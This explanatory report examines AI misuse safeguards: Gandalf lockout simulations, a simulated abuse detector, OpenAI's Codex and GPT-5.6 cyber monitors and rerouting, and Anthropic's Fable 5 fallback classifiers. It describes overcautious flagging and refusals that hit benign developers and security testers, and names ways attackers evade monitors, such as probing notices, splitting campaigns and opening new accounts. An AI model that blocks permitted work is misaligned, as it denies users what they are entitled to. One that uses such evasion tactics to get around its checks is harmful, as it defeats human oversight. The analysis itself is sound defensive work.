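Counting blocked prompts misses some of the harm to benign users. A defence written into the model's instructions affects every reply, including replies to users no detector has flagged. Pfister and colleagues compared answers to benign prompts with and without instructions to protect the password. With GPT-4, the detailed instructions shortened the median answer by about 15% and also shifted its content, while the one-line instruction shortened it by only about 2%. With GPT-4o, a later model that they tested by resubmitting prompts, the detailed instructions shortened answers by about 11%.

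The researchers interpret this as a sign of worse answers, which is plausible, but they did not measure quality directly, and a shorter answer can be better. They measured content by how similar the two texts were, and two answers from an unchanged model would also differ somewhat. The finding does show that a refusal rate near zero cannot establish that a defence does not harm benign users. It also gives a reason to prefer an adaptive defence, because a system that adds cautious instructions only after a flag would not change most users' answers.

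### What a lockout would have added

Pfister and colleagues simulated the lockout on completed sessions, so no player was locked out during the game. They selected sessions from the general and wizard versions in which the player had obtained the password with a final prompt that none of the three middle defences blocked. These attackers were particularly difficult, because blocking prompts one at a time would have stopped none of them. The researchers then ran every earlier prompt from those sessions through the defences and counted the flags to see whether the player would have reached the limit before finding the winning prompt.

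With the combined defence and a limit of three flags, the lockout stopped 75% of these attacks. The paper's curves for other limits show that a lower limit stops more attackers but locks out more benign users. For λ = 0.4, with borderline prompts standing in for benign use, the best limit was two flags. That weight would suit the imaginary service only if a successful attacker did about 15,000 times as much harm as locking out one benign session. Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025), an article about the research on the company's website, recommends adaptive defences more broadly. Its example is blocking users after four suspicious prompts, which it says significantly improves security "without large impacts on usability". The same page advertises Lakera Guard, the company's product for protecting such applications.

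Lockouts work because successful attacks take repeated attempts, and an attacker who is stopped after a few flagged prompts usually doesn't get to send the one that would have worked. Players who beat GPT-4 set up as a general chatbot had sent an average of 4.7 prompts against the one-line instruction, 33.9 against the detailed instructions and 86.6 against the combined defence.

Suppose each of an attacker's attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding and otherwise sets off a flag. Without a lockout, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never succeeding. Locking the session at the fourth flag raises that chance to 66% (0.9⁴), because the attacker is locked out if the first four attempts fail.

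For benign users, Pfister and colleagues assumed that each prompt has the same chance, p, of a false positive, independently of the others. The number of flags in a session of n prompts then follows the binomial distribution, and a limit of T flags gives

SCR = probability of fewer than T flags in n prompts

The table applies this to two invented benign users, an ordinary user and a security tester whose work involves discussing attacks all day. Each sends 50 prompts, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary user's prompts and 30% of the tester's.

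| Session locks at | Attackers who fail | Ordinary users locked out | Security testers locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 90% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| Second flag | 81% | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| Third flag | 73% | 1.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Fourth flag | 66% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Eighth flag | 43% | Under 0.001% | 99% |
| Never | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the limit from one flag to four lowers security by 24 percentage points but cuts wrongful lockouts of ordinary users from 39% of sessions to 0.2%. At λ = 0.91, the weight derived earlier, a limit of four flags gives the highest V if all benign users are ordinary ones, so Lakera's example is reasonable for a service like this one. However, even a limit of eight flags locks out almost all of the testers.

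The SCR also counts a session as completed if the system refuses up to T − 1 of its prompts. A benign user who is refused three times but not locked out is therefore counted the same as one who is never refused. Under the paper's original definition of the SCR, a benign session with even one blocked prompt does not count as completed.

### Flags that cluster on the same people

False positives tend to cluster on people like the testers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Someone whose second question about password storage sets off the forbidden-word check will probably set it off again with the third. Four flags in one session would be strong evidence of hostility if they were independent, but here the later flags mostly repeat the information in the first, that this person writes about passwords.

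Suppose that 2% of benign users are security testers with a flag rate of 30%, and that the rest have a rate of about 0.4%, so that the average is still 1%. With 50 prompts each and a limit of four flags, the system locks out about 2.0% of benign users, nearly all of them testers. An operator who knew only the average flag rate and assumed that flags were independent would expect 0.16%.

When false positives cluster, a lockout is also a much weaker sign of hostility. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker of the kind described above, about 4% of locked sessions are hostile when false positives are independent, but only about 0.3% when they cluster. Among people who write about security, the fourth flag is not evidence of hostility. Testers reach it more often than attackers do, because about a third of attackers succeed before then.

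A lockout might still be worth having on this measure. At λ = 0.91, V rises from 0.92 without a lockout to 0.95 with one, even after counting the testers. But V averages over all benign users, so a developer who looks only at V will not notice that almost all the harm falls on one profession.

The illustrative rates seem realistic given the Gandalf data. With GPT-4's measured flag rates for the combined defence, the formula predicts that locking a session at the fourth flag would lock out about 0.05% of 20-prompt sessions of ordinary prompts and about 81% of those of borderline prompts. The second figure is very uncertain because the borderline set is so small. The 95% confidence interval for its flag rate runs from about 16% to 40%, which corresponds to locking out 38% to 98% of sessions. Real users also mix the two kinds of prompt, and the researchers wrote the borderline ones specifically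 to trigger the defences. Even so, the whole range is far above the near-zero rate for ordinary prompts.

A count of flags ignores the unflagged prompts in between, which can help to separate attackers from testers. In the example, 66% of attackers have all of their first four prompts flagged, compared with fewer than 1% of testers, whose four flags are typically spread over about 13 prompts. A limit on the share of prompts flagged would therefore spare most testers. However, attackers can lower their share by adding harmless questions, which does not help them against a simple count.

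### How far the result carries over

The estimate assumes that a locked-out attacker gives up. In the example, an attacker facing a limit of four flags has a 34% chance of success in each session. Over five fresh sessions, the chance of failing every time is 12%, the same as for 20 attempts without a lockout. If attackers can open new sessions freely, the lockout only adds a little inconvenience. Restrictions on whole accounts, such as those in OpenAI's safeguards for Codex, are harder to escape, but their value still depends on how hard it is to open a new account. A locked-out benign user may be less willing than an attacker to start again, particularly if the session contained hours of work.

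The recorded players also had no reason to ration their attempts, because they played without a lockout. They saw the replies of the defence they faced, but the researchers later counted flags from defences that some players had never faced. Someone who knew about the limit might practise on another model first and save the best prompts for the target. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how many determined attackers a lockout would stop. However, the sessions came from the most successful players, and a lockout might stop a larger share of less skilful ones.

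Gandalf players are also volunteers trying to win a game. They risk nothing if caught and gain nothing of value if they succeed, so they may be more playful and less persistent than criminals. Success is also unusually easy to judge, because it depends only on whether the password has been revealed. When a chatbot answers a dual-use question about malware, nobody can tell from the conversation whether any harm followed. Pfister and colleagues acknowledged that the game's narrow scope limits how far its results generalise, and they called for adaptive defences that use a session's history in subtler ways than a count.

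### Detectors that are more accurate than their labels

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, studied a detector of that subtler kind. It tracks how fast and how regularly a user sends requests, how repetitive they are, how many the model has refused over the past week, and whether the account shares devices or addresses with others. No public data set records which users of a real AI service were hostile, so Lee simulated such a data set for an imaginary company.

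The simulation addresses some of the gaps in Gandalf. Attackers run each campaign across several accounts. Distillation campaigns, which query a model systematically to train a competing one, use about 12 on average. The accounts behave like those of casual users at first. When the company suspends some of them, a sophisticated operator moves the work to the remaining accounts, each of which can take on up to three times its normal load. An operator gives up only after losing 70% of the accounts.

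Lee trained one detector and scored it on the same sessions against three sets of labels. The true labels, which identify every hostile user, are available only because the sessions are simulated. Investigators' labels are correct, but they arrive late and cover only some of the attackers. Operational labels, which are what a company would have most of the time, come largely from its own past decisions to suspend accounts. They contain missed attackers and benign users who were wrongly suspended. Each error applies to an account's sessions as a group, because an analyst who decides that an account is malicious tends to reinterpret everything it has done.

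The main metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. The detector scores each session by how hostile it looks, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging. A strict threshold produces few flags, most of them correct. Relaxing it raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that ranks every hostile session above every benign one scores 1, and one that ranks them at random scores about the base rate of hostile sessions.

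| Labels used for scoring | Sessions labelled hostile | AUPRC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigators' | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

The recall and precision figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%, measured against the labels in that row. The detector is the same throughout, so the fall from 0.993 to 0.313 is due entirely to the labels. Most of the fall is due to wrong or missing labels, and part is due to fewer sessions being labelled hostile, which lowers even a random ranking's score.

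Lee concluded that operators who rely on incomplete labels risk seriously underestimating their detectors. Suppose a detector flags 100 sessions, of which 90 are hostile, but the operator has identified only 30 of those. The operator would count the other 60 as false positives and measure the detector's precision as 30% instead of 90%.

The opposite error is more worrying for benign users. If the company wrongly suspended a group of security testers, its operational labels record them as hostile. A new detector trained on those labels may learn to flag similar people, and the company would count each of those flags as correct. These clustered false positives then disappear from the statistics. A published false-positive rate could therefore be too high or too low, and readers cannot tell which without knowing how the company decided who was benign.

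The score of 0.993 doesn't show how well the detector would work on real services. Lee called it an optimistic ceiling and left open how far the detector had just relearned the rules built into the simulator. Attackers were also common in the simulation. If only one session in 10,000 were hostile, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 1% instead of 77%. A detector that ranks sessions well can also still classify them badly. When the system chose the most probable label for each session, it almost never identified distillation, because benign use was so much more common. Giving each type of attack its own threshold barely helped with distillation until Lee also required a benign probability of at least 95% to label a session benign when an attack type had passed its threshold.

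An operator can improve on these labels by having people review a random sample of flagged sessions, which gives a direct estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed attackers are scattered among the unflagged sessions. Lee calculated that if one request in 10,000 is hostile, finding 1,000 hostile examples would require reviewing about ten million requests. Even careful reviewers would disagree about the dual-use cases.

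## OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Codex: monitoring, rerouting and account restrictions

In February 2026 OpenAI began monitoring Codex, its agent for writing, running and debugging programs, for hostile use, and published some of the monitor's error rates. The agent's new model that month, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out this level of capability in its tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model under unusually tight controls and delayed full access for developers.

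OpenAI wanted to obstruct attackers without getting in the way of ordinary programmers, or of security professionals who use attackers' techniques to test their own defences.

### From the prompt to human review

Codex's first safeguard is its model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk security work and to refuse, or steer away from, practical help with harm such as stealing passwords. For requests in between, the model gives a "safe completion", the most helpful answer it can without the dangerous details. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex followed company policy slightly less often than the earlier GPT-5.2-Thinking but was more helpful with legitimate security work.

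Outside the model, a two-stage monitor checks prompts, the agent's use of tools and its responses. A fast classifier first decides whether the text is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second language model, called the reasoning monitor, applies OpenAI's written policy and assigns the text to one of three levels, or to none.

| Level | What it covers | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker | The model helps in full |
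| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated searches for vulnerabilities, large-scale scanning | Open to logged-in users at first, under monitoring; frequent users must verify their identity |
| Harmful actions | Working malware, stolen passwords or data, and destructive acts on other people's systems | The model should refuse, and the account may lose access |

The developer's program could belong to any of these levels. A simple check of the company's own server is low-risk, while an automated search for unknown flaws is high-risk. If the server belongs to someone who never agreed to the test, breaking into it is a harmful action. The request may not include who owns the server, and the user could lie about it.

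When the monitor assigns text to either of the top two levels, OpenAI can block it or send the request to a less capable model, which in Codex was GPT-5.2. The flag also counts against the account, whose accumulated risk OpenAI tracks through strikes. Flagged sessions trigger further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. At this stage, OpenAI considers how much harm the account could do and what its user appears to intend. It may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

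The monitor therefore classifies the content of a request, and OpenAI considers the user's intent separately only when it later assesses the account. This means the monitor can correctly flag requests from a penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. OpenAI called account-level enforcement a relatively coarse tool and acknowledged that it would catch valuable work. On the same day, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme of verified access for defenders.

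### What the published error rates mean

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 90% on a sample representing real traffic, so up to a tenth of security-related text may never reach the reasoning monitor. OpenAI did not report the classifier's precision, but a false positive has little effect on the user because it only sends the text to the reasoning monitor.

The reasoning monitor's figures matter more to users. It had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on user prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's responses. The table converts these figures into cases per 1,000, where "dangerous" means high-risk dual use or harmful action.

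| | User prompts | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per 1,000 flags | 371 | 241 |
| Wrong flags per 1,000 flags | 629 | 759 |
| Dangerous cases flagged per 1,000 | 778 | 888 |
| Dangerous cases missed per 1,000 | 222 | 112 |

In this test, most flags were wrong. For each correct flag there were about 1.7 wrong ones on prompts and 3.1 on responses.

OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, so these are not the error rates on ordinary traffic. Some cases were jailbreaks, prompts written to get round the safeguards, that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Including them would tend to lower recall. Others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, where harmless cases are hardest to recognise, which would tend to lower precision. The monitor probably makes fewer mistakes of both kinds on ordinary traffic.

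Its precision could still be lower on real traffic, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than in the test. At the base rate and recall of the imaginary service in the first section, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts would have a precision of about 8%. If it wrongly flagged 0.005% of them, its precision would be about 64%.

The published figures also do not give the false-positive rate within the test, because OpenAI did not publish the ratio of harmless to dangerous prompts. For every 1,000 dangerous prompts in the test, the monitor flagged 778 of them, along with 1,319 harmless prompts. If the test contained 2,000 harmless prompts per 1,000 dangerous ones, the monitor wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless prompts. If it contained 10,000, the monitor wrongly flagged about 13%.

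A flag counted as correct if it matched the label that cybersecurity experts had assigned by hand under the taxonomy, so a penetration tester's request for an advanced exploit would be a correct flag even if the work was fully authorised. Of the 371 correct flags per 1,000 on prompts, an unknown number would fall on benign users. Because the labels described text rather than people, the test could not measure the share of flags that point to actual adversaries, which can only be lower than the published precision.

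OpenAI acknowledged that experts may disagree about how to label borderline cases. The blogger thezvi argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that blind spots shared by the experts are a bigger problem than disagreement, because a category of attack they all missed would look harmless in every test.

### Recall first, and its cost

OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, even if this reduced precision. It accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk uses of the model.

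The threshold rule from the first section supports this choice when the countermeasure is mild and the possible harm is great. At a precision of 37.1%, rerouting a flagged prompt is worthwhile if a correct reroute prevents more than 1.7 times as much harm as a wrong one causes. For a flagged response, the ratio must exceed 3.1. A criminal intrusion can easily do thousands of times as much harm as a weaker answer to one programming question. However, the rule counts only harm that rerouting prevents. If GPT-5.2 could give the attacker most of the same help, or if the attacker could switch to a competitor's model, rerouting would prevent little harm even when the flag is correct.

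OpenAI listed the limited precision of its monitoring among the remaining risks, because false positives add to automated and human review and can delay the discovery of malicious users. Axelsson made much the same point about intrusion detection a quarter of a century earlier. An analyst who reviewed 12 flagged responses an hour, the pace Erbacher assumed for alarms, would see about three correct flags and nine wrong ones at the test's precision. High recall helps only if someone reviews the correct flags in time, at least where the defence depends on finding and banning an attacker rather than blocking a single answer.

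OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute assigned red-teamers to attack the safeguards. They found ways past the monitor, but OpenAI judged that the remaining layers reduced the risk enough to launch. The sensitive monitor therefore burdened benign users even though skilled attackers could still evade it. It is still useful because less skilled attackers may fail to evade it, and successful ones may still accumulate flags on their accounts.

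### The complaints of February 2026

Within days of the launch, some users noticed that Codex had become slower or less capable. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a Pro subscriber reported that the model worked normally on the morning of 12 February but was much slower and noticeably different that afternoon. The subscriber switched on Codex's detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A user who had already verified their identity with OpenAI also reported that the rerouting had come back.

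In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a participant accused the company of taking the model away from paying users through false cybersecurity flags. In another thread, *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user complained that access now required government identification and a selfie video. To people who considered the original flag a mistake, proving their identity seemed too much to ask for a service they had already paid for.

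Some of the flagged work had no obvious connection with hacking. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* collects reports that users filed in Codex's public GitHub repository between February and April. One user was reorganising a user interface, another was preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third was changing a video downloader that used his own browser cookies. An OpenAI collaborator promised to use one of the reports to tune the classifier. Vaughan, who wrote the paper, suggested that code for logins, cookies and network protocols resembles code used in attacks. That is a plausible cause, but he was inferring it from outside OpenAI, and the users were describing their own cases. The reports show that people doing ordinary programming were flagged, but not how often.

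OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety*, a page of its Codex documentation, that automated monitors could mistake legitimate work for suspicious activity and that it was still calibrating them. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". To regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, affected users could join Trusted Access or report a mistake with a feedback command.

A claim circulated online that a bug had flagged users by mistake, that OpenAI had fixed it and that those users needed to do nothing. The *Cyber Safety* page mentions no bug and gives no number of affected users. Fixing a bug would stop the false flags it caused, but an imprecise monitor will keep flagging some of the same people. If there was a bug, some users may have submitted identity documents to clear a flag that would have disappeared anyway. OpenAI's estimate does not show how many people were affected, since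 a very small share of traffic can include a much larger share of security researchers.

Account-level restrictions could also explain the flags on harmless work. OpenAI wrote that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, so in February it was restricting whole accounts. A user whose work on a login system had set off the monitor in the morning could then have a routine change to a web page rerouted in the afternoon. To the user, it would look as if the monitor had flagged the web page change, when it had flagged only the login work.

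Like the Gandalf lockout, account-level rerouting falls mainly on people whose work resembles an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI rerouted an account after three flags in a month and that each user sent 2,000 requests in that time. A user with a 0.01% chance of a wrong flag on each request would have about a 0.1% chance of being rerouted to a weaker model. For a developer of login software with a 0.1% chance per request, the chance of being rerouted would be about 32%. A tenfold higher flag rate would therefore make rerouting nearly 300 times as likely. Rerouting would also apply to all the developer's later requests, even though only a few earlier ones were flagged.

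OpenAI still had a good reason to look at accounts, because it found that the most serious cyber risks come from sustained campaigns, which are hard to judge from a single action. An attacker might also divide a campaign into many small tasks that each look like low-risk dual use, and a monitor that considers each request separately could miss the plan entirely. The account's history is the natural place to look for it, but an operator can use that history as evidence without downgrading everything the account does.

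### Whether to tell a flagged user

Notifying users when they are flagged would address the complaints about silent rerouting, but it would also alert attackers, and a better classifier would not solve that problem. In the Gandalf game, attackers learned from each reply how to improve their next prompt, and a notice would make that easier. An attacker who sees a notice after a rejected prompt can change a few words at a time until the notice stops appearing. Without one, the attacker gets a weaker answer and may attribute it to the prompt or the model. Notices also help someone trying to stay below a strike limit, because they show when to slow down or switch accounts.

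Benign users who are not told that they have been rerouted cannot report the mistake or verify their identity. They may spend hours rewriting instructions that were already fine. A programmer who believes that GPT-5.3-Codex made a difficult change may also check it less carefully than if they knew GPT-5.2 had made it.

OpenAI also loses information, because it relied partly on user reports to find false positives, and users do not report reroutes they do not notice. As in Lee's simulation, mistakes that nobody identifies are missing from the operator's labels, so the monitor can appear more precise than it is.

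Attackers could also detect a switch of model without being notified. The Pro subscriber found the responding model's name in Codex's logs, and anyone able to use Codex for serious hacking could find it there too, or write a short script to check it after every request. The lack of a notice mainly hid the switch from people who had no reason to suspect one.

A user notified that their entire account has moved to a weaker model learns the account's status but not which prompt caused the change, whereas a notice about a single request identifies the offending prompt almost exactly. Moving to request-level checks therefore gives attackers better feedback, although it spares benign users much of the disruption. An operator can reveal less by withholding the reason for the flag, but telling users that something has changed still gives attackers some information.

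OpenAI chose to tell users when it rerouted their requests. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, a test version of the command-line program already displayed a message when this happened, and other versions of Codex would do so within days. The page did not describe the earlier lack of notices as a deliberate defence, so OpenAI may simply not have finished building them. Anthropic later faced a similar choice about notifying users when it adopted a fallback for Claude Fable 5.

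### Extra checks for GPT-5.6

By 2 June, OpenAI had withdrawn both GPT-5.3-Codex and its fallback from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and a member of OpenAI's developer forum was asking for GPT-5.3-Codex back (KenkoGeek, 2026). With the GPT-5.6 models that followed, OpenAI changed how it responds to a flag. For Sol and Terra, it added activation classifiers, which look for signs of harmful content in the model's internal state while it is writing. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer if it detects such signs, and a separate check determines whether to continue or block it.

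According to an early version of OpenAI's help article, users would see a message that their request needed additional safety checks and could take longer. The answer would continue if it passed the checks; otherwise, the user would see "This content can't be shown". While waiting, the user could retry the request with Luna, a faster and less capable GPT-5.6 model that did not use these checks. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently.

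This was only a partial move to request-level checks. The current request could trigger a check, but so could a high volume of recent requests about cybersecurity or biology that OpenAI's systems classified as risky. In the second case, checks could run on every request to Sol or Terra, even on unrelated subjects. OpenAI planned to apply this heightened checking across Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow down the other. It was temporary, but new risky activity could extend it.

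The account's history thus still determined how closely OpenAI checked each request, but it no longer decided the outcome. A benign developer with a suspicious history would wait longer and then usually get the stronger model's answer. This was a much milder burden than in February, but if each check took ten seconds, a developer making 2,000 requests a month would still wait about five and a half hours in total. Appeals were also weak. Users could give a response a thumbs-down, but this did not immediately remove account-level checks. If OpenAI repeatedly blocked clearly benign or authorised work, the user had to contact support.

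The messages had also become less specific. Older messages told users that their conversations had multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk, while the newer one said only that a request needed more checks. The new wording is less accusatory and gives attackers less information, but it also tells benign users less about whether the problem is the current request or their account. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the later version of the help article, omits the explanation of account-level checks and the option to retry with Luna, though this alone does not establish that OpenAI abandoned either.

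In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and acknowledged that they could create friction for benign users. Better recall is very unlikely to explain most of this increase. If the earlier monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts even on hard cases, perfect recall would have raised the number caught by less than a third. The rest of the increase would have to come from other changes, such as a broader definition of harm, more attacks, blocking requests that were previously rerouted, or more false positives. The tenfold figure doesn't separate these contributions.

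### Suspensions for API customers

Companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products through an API (a programming interface) face different rules. A single API customer may send requests from thousands of people whom OpenAI cannot tell apart. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to a model when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic exceeds undisclosed thresholds. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy".

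OpenAI may suspend a customer's entire organisation if the customer does not supply a safety identifier, a code unique to each of its users. When the customer supplies one, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that this was meant to reduce harm to benign applications.

A large service has strong reasons to supply these identifiers. Suppose each of its 10,000 users has a one-in-10,000 chance each week of triggering a suspension by mistake. With identifiers, an average of one user a week would be wrongly suspended. Without them, the whole service would have about a 63% chance each week of losing access. The risk would be higher if OpenAI added up flags across the organisation without adjusting its threshold for size, because false positives alone could then push a busy, benign service over the limit.

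The identifier keeps one user's flag from affecting others, but it doesn't help a user whom the monitor has misjudged. It also depends on the customer. If a banned user can open a new account with the same service and receive a new identifier, OpenAI will treat them as a new user. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card acknowledges that OpenAI's own controls may also fail to recognise banned users who return under new identities.

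When an organisation has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, and the error can arrive after part of an answer has appeared. OpenAI presumably relies more on immediate checks here because it cannot review stored conversations later. It can still suspend a user or the whole organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold.

Suspensions last seven days, and customers who believe OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner. The limit means that a mistaken suspension ends even if nobody reviews it. But a business whose product depends on the model may lose customers during that week, while an attacker with other accounts or suppliers could more easily wait it out. The suspension may therefore do more harm to a benign business than to an attacker.

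### GPT-6 Astra and accounts assessed as higher risk

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level, which is above High. With the right tools, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new use of an account's estimated risk. For accounts assessed as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of potentially dangerous cyber requests, and the monitors use more context. Two users can therefore send Astra the same request and receive different answers because OpenAI assesses their accounts differently.

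According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to adjust this boundary. This is an improvement on moving the whole account to GPT-5.2, because a flagged user still gets the strongest model for other work. But the wider refusals cover more dual-use requests, which are the ones a security researcher needs help with. The user may also find the restriction harder to recognise than a reroute, after which the other model's name appears in the logs. A stricter refusal comes from the model the user selected, and the user has no obvious way to tell whether anyone else would have received the same answer. Neither announcement explains how OpenAI decides that an account is higher risk, or whether it tells the user.

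OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure resistance to attackers, not how often Astra refuses defenders. Across challenging requests in general, OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than Sol and was better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. For cybersecurity, however, it expected the safeguards at launch to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Fortune (2026) gave the example of someone who asks for help finding and patching a vulnerability and is mistaken for an attacker.

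Astra's users can also encounter a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent, rather than the user, is exceeding its authority. It can stop a task even when the user's request was legitimate. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

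Most of the earlier rules appear to carry over to Astra. The API safeguards apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical, which by that wording includes Astra. However, the page names only two models for security work, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The help article on additional checks covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API without naming a model. For advanced defensive work, OpenAI initially limited Astra to a small group of testers and planned to admit more people through Daybreak, its later verified-access programme. Until then, a defender whom the monitor misjudged could not obtain those capabilities just by proving their identity.

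## Claude Fable 5: sending flagged requests to a less capable model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with fallback to a less capable model as its standard response to flagged requests. OpenAI's Codex had also rerouted requests, at first without telling users, but as one of several responses. Fable 5 automated a switch that Anthropic had previously left to users. When the safety filters on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped a conversation, Anthropic had suggested continuing it on Claude Sonnet 4.

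### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else gets Fable 5, whose classifiers pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

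The classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by querying it). A fourth set covers a few tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips. Anthropic did not at first try to separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones, and sent most biology requests to the less capable model.

According to the system card for the two models (Anthropic, 2026), the cyber classifiers screen all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and their combined output determines whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, with more weight on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

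Anthropic designed the classifiers to catch dual-use security work as well as plainly harmful requests. They are therefore working as intended when they flag an authorised penetration tester, as OpenAI's monitor was.

### What a flagged user sees and can do

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged request in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again. Anthropic suggests editing the message first.

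The classifiers also read files, web search results, saved memories and data from connected services, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or send it to a less capable model. If Opus blocks the request too, someone doing defensive security work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the limits on Opus. Users can also report a mistaken flag, but Anthropic presents these reports as a way to improve the classifiers, not as an appeal.

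Companies that use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal by default when a request is flagged. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response usually names the category that triggered the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio", and developers must turn on fallback to a substitute model themselves. Once a conversation has fallen back, its later requests go straight to the substitute for about an hour. If the substitute is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal.

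### The published figures

Anthropic published much more about how well the classifiers resist attackers than about how often they flag benign users.

| Quantity | Anthropic's figure at launch |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which the safeguards trigger | Under 5% on average |
| Share of benign requests or users flagged | Not published |
| Share of flags that are correct | Not published |
| Recall on real hostile traffic | Not published |
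| Exploit-writing test sessions flagged | 407 of 410 |
| Simple attack tasks an automated red-teamer completed | 5%, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |

The first figure includes both correct and mistaken flags. If 4% of sessions fell back and one session in 10,000 were hostile, at most one in 400 of the sessions that fell back would be hostile. The rate also varies between users, which the average doesn't show. A programmer who never works on security or biology may never see a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly.

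According to the system card, Fable refused 0.01% of benign requests about sensitive subjects in Anthropic's API tests and 0.49% in its app tests. Model switching was active in these tests, so a benign request that Opus answered presumably counted as a success. These figures are therefore not false-positive rates, because a system that relies on fallback can refuse almost no benign requests and still move many benign users to a weaker model.

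Anthropic measures false positives by category but has not published the rates. Since at least September 2026, it has charged for some refusals that arrive before any output, to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It charges in biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity. Benign users in the first three categories can therefore be charged for requests that were wrongly refused.

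The evidence on misuse is stronger, though most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. In the exploit-writing test, the model tried to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 99% of sessions, after an average of 27 turns. That is early in a task with a budget of 300 turns, but an adversary with a short task might finish before being flagged.

The automated red-teamer had up to 400 conversational turns for each task and could rewind or restart the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. In a public contest, people spent about 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's, and did not find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Participants could not rewind a blocked conversation or automate their attacks through the API.

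Red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single offensive questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but by launch they had not reliably got it to complete a long attack.

### Complaints in June 2026

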